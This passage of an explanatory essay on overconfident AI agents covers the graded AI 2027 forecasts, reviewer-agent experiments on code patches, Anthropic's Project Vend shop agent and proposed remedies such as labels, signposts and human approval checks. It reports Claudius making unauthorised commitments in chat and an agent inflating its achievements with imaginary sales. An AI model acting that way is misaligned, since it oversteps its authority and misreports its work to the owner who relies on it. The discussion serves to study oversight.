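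In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but working events out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if each is unlikely. That is a good reason to write a scenario, but because of that detail, the whole AI 2027 story was never likely to happen as written.

The year in the title also caused confusion. When the group began writing, the story's timeline was close to the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, who thought things were equally likely to happen sooner or later than that. By publication his median had moved to 2028. He still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but the most likely of many years can have a fairly low probability. The website explained this in a footnote, which probably reached far fewer readers than the title did. AI Futures Project's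 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later objected to substantial errors in news reports, and lists the belief that the group had been confident about 2027 as a common misunderstanding.

The detail did make it possible to check the scenario. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared it with what had happened by then. On quantitative measures, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 24 months after its start would take about 37 months. The 65% figure is a relative speed, not the share of predictions that came true or the probability of the scenario.

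| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group graded its own work and may have been generous, but it published the individual predictions and chose a lower average than the 75% it would have got by counting each prediction equally. It rejected that figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Vague predictions were easier to mark as correct. For example, the group accepted its prediction that AI models would be "frequently updated", though a reader objected that the scenario had never said how often that was. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later regraded the predictions and put the pace at about 70% to 90%.

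### Remedies that people have tried

Telling an agent to look for bugs is the best-tested remedy for these overestimates. In one task, a standard reviewer gave a plausible one-line patch an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to find problems traced what the program did with the new information, found that a later step would drop it, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. Across all the tasks, this instruction brought estimates closer to reality for every model and cut the share of failed patches rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

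But some of the gain comes only from lower confidence overall. GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for those that failed, so they were barely better at separating good patches from bad ones. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that they found some real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant. In another case, the agent looking for bugs found only minor concerns and gave 85% to a patch that failed.

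If an agent's only problem is overconfidence, its owner can use its past results to correct its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues found that this kind of statistical correction calibrated GPT's estimates better than looking for bugs did. The correction requires a record of similar tasks, and it helps the owner predict how many plans will fail, but not much in predicting which ones. Showing the agent its past failures takes less effort, but in Barkan and colleagues' experiment it improved the decisions of only some models.

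In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic made Claudius use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes with the most impact. But Claudius also got a newer model and better tools in the same phase, and nobody ran a second shop without the checks for comparison, so the size of the checks' effect is unknown.

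Putting another agent, Seymour Cash, in charge helped much less. It reduced discounts by about 80%, but it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night, and one message listed "$527+infinite pipeline" as an achievement, adding imaginary future sales to real ones. A reviewer seems to need a different task, such as finding the flaw, and not just a higher rank. Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee better judgments either. In a test with 25 patches, GPT rated Gemini's patches lower than its own but was no better at telling which of Gemini's worked.

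### Remedies that still need a test

Labels are the most direct answer to a problem of wording. An agent could mark each statement about the future as possible, expected or intended, and add what nobody has checked. The onion proposal might then have looked like this:

| Statement | Label | Not yet checked |
|---|---|---|
| Onions cost about $0.65 a pound in January | Possible | Both suppliers' quotes, and anything about January |
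| The shop signs a contract for 400 pounds | Intended | The law, and approval by a person |
| Similar contracts work for other goods | Possible | Whether this one works |

None of the experiments above tested whether readers make better decisions with such labels. The AI 2027 footnote suggests that a label has to appear next to the claim, and the onion message suggests that agents can write one and then go ahead anyway. "Expected" should also come with a probability and an exact outcome, because two people can agree with the word and have very different numbers in mind. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to define Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI precisely enough to check, and then gave it a chance of about 6%.

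Stating a plan's assumptions would help the reader find its weakest step. An assumption is most useful when it includes the point at which the plan stops making sense, as in "this works only if the baker charges less than $2 a loaf". An agent can't list an assumption it has overlooked, so a reviewer told to attack the plan should add to the list. Nobody has yet tested listing assumptions together with this kind of review on plans like the shop's.

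Signposts turn an uncertain statement into something a person can check later. AI Futures Project describes its method as writing a concrete path, waiting, comparing it with events, and adjusting. In early 2026 it listed measures to watch next, including revenue, coding performance and how much AI speeds up research. The grading shows that people can carry out this method, but not that signposts improve their forecasts or plans. For the shop, a signpost could be "if the new baker hasn't confirmed by Saturday noon, keep the old one", and following it would have prevented the empty shelves.

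The last safeguard is a check before any commitment. Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, so a person had to approve each purchase. But Claudius could still promise a price, a delivery or a job in a chat message, which is how the onion contract and the offer to the security officer came about. A check on payments alone misses most of the commitments other people rely on, so the check would also have to cover contracts, prices quoted to customers, delivery dates, job offers and cancellations, including the owner's cancellation of her old baker.

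Checking everything would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. If a check costs $5 of the owner's time and a bad commitment costs $200, checking is worthwhile when more than 2.5% of such commitments are bad, assuming the check catches them. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide to which commitments to check, since many failed patches got high ratings. The owner can instead decide based on how much she could lose and whether she can undo the commitment. She could let the agent choose tomorrow's sandwiches without a check but require her signature for the lease.
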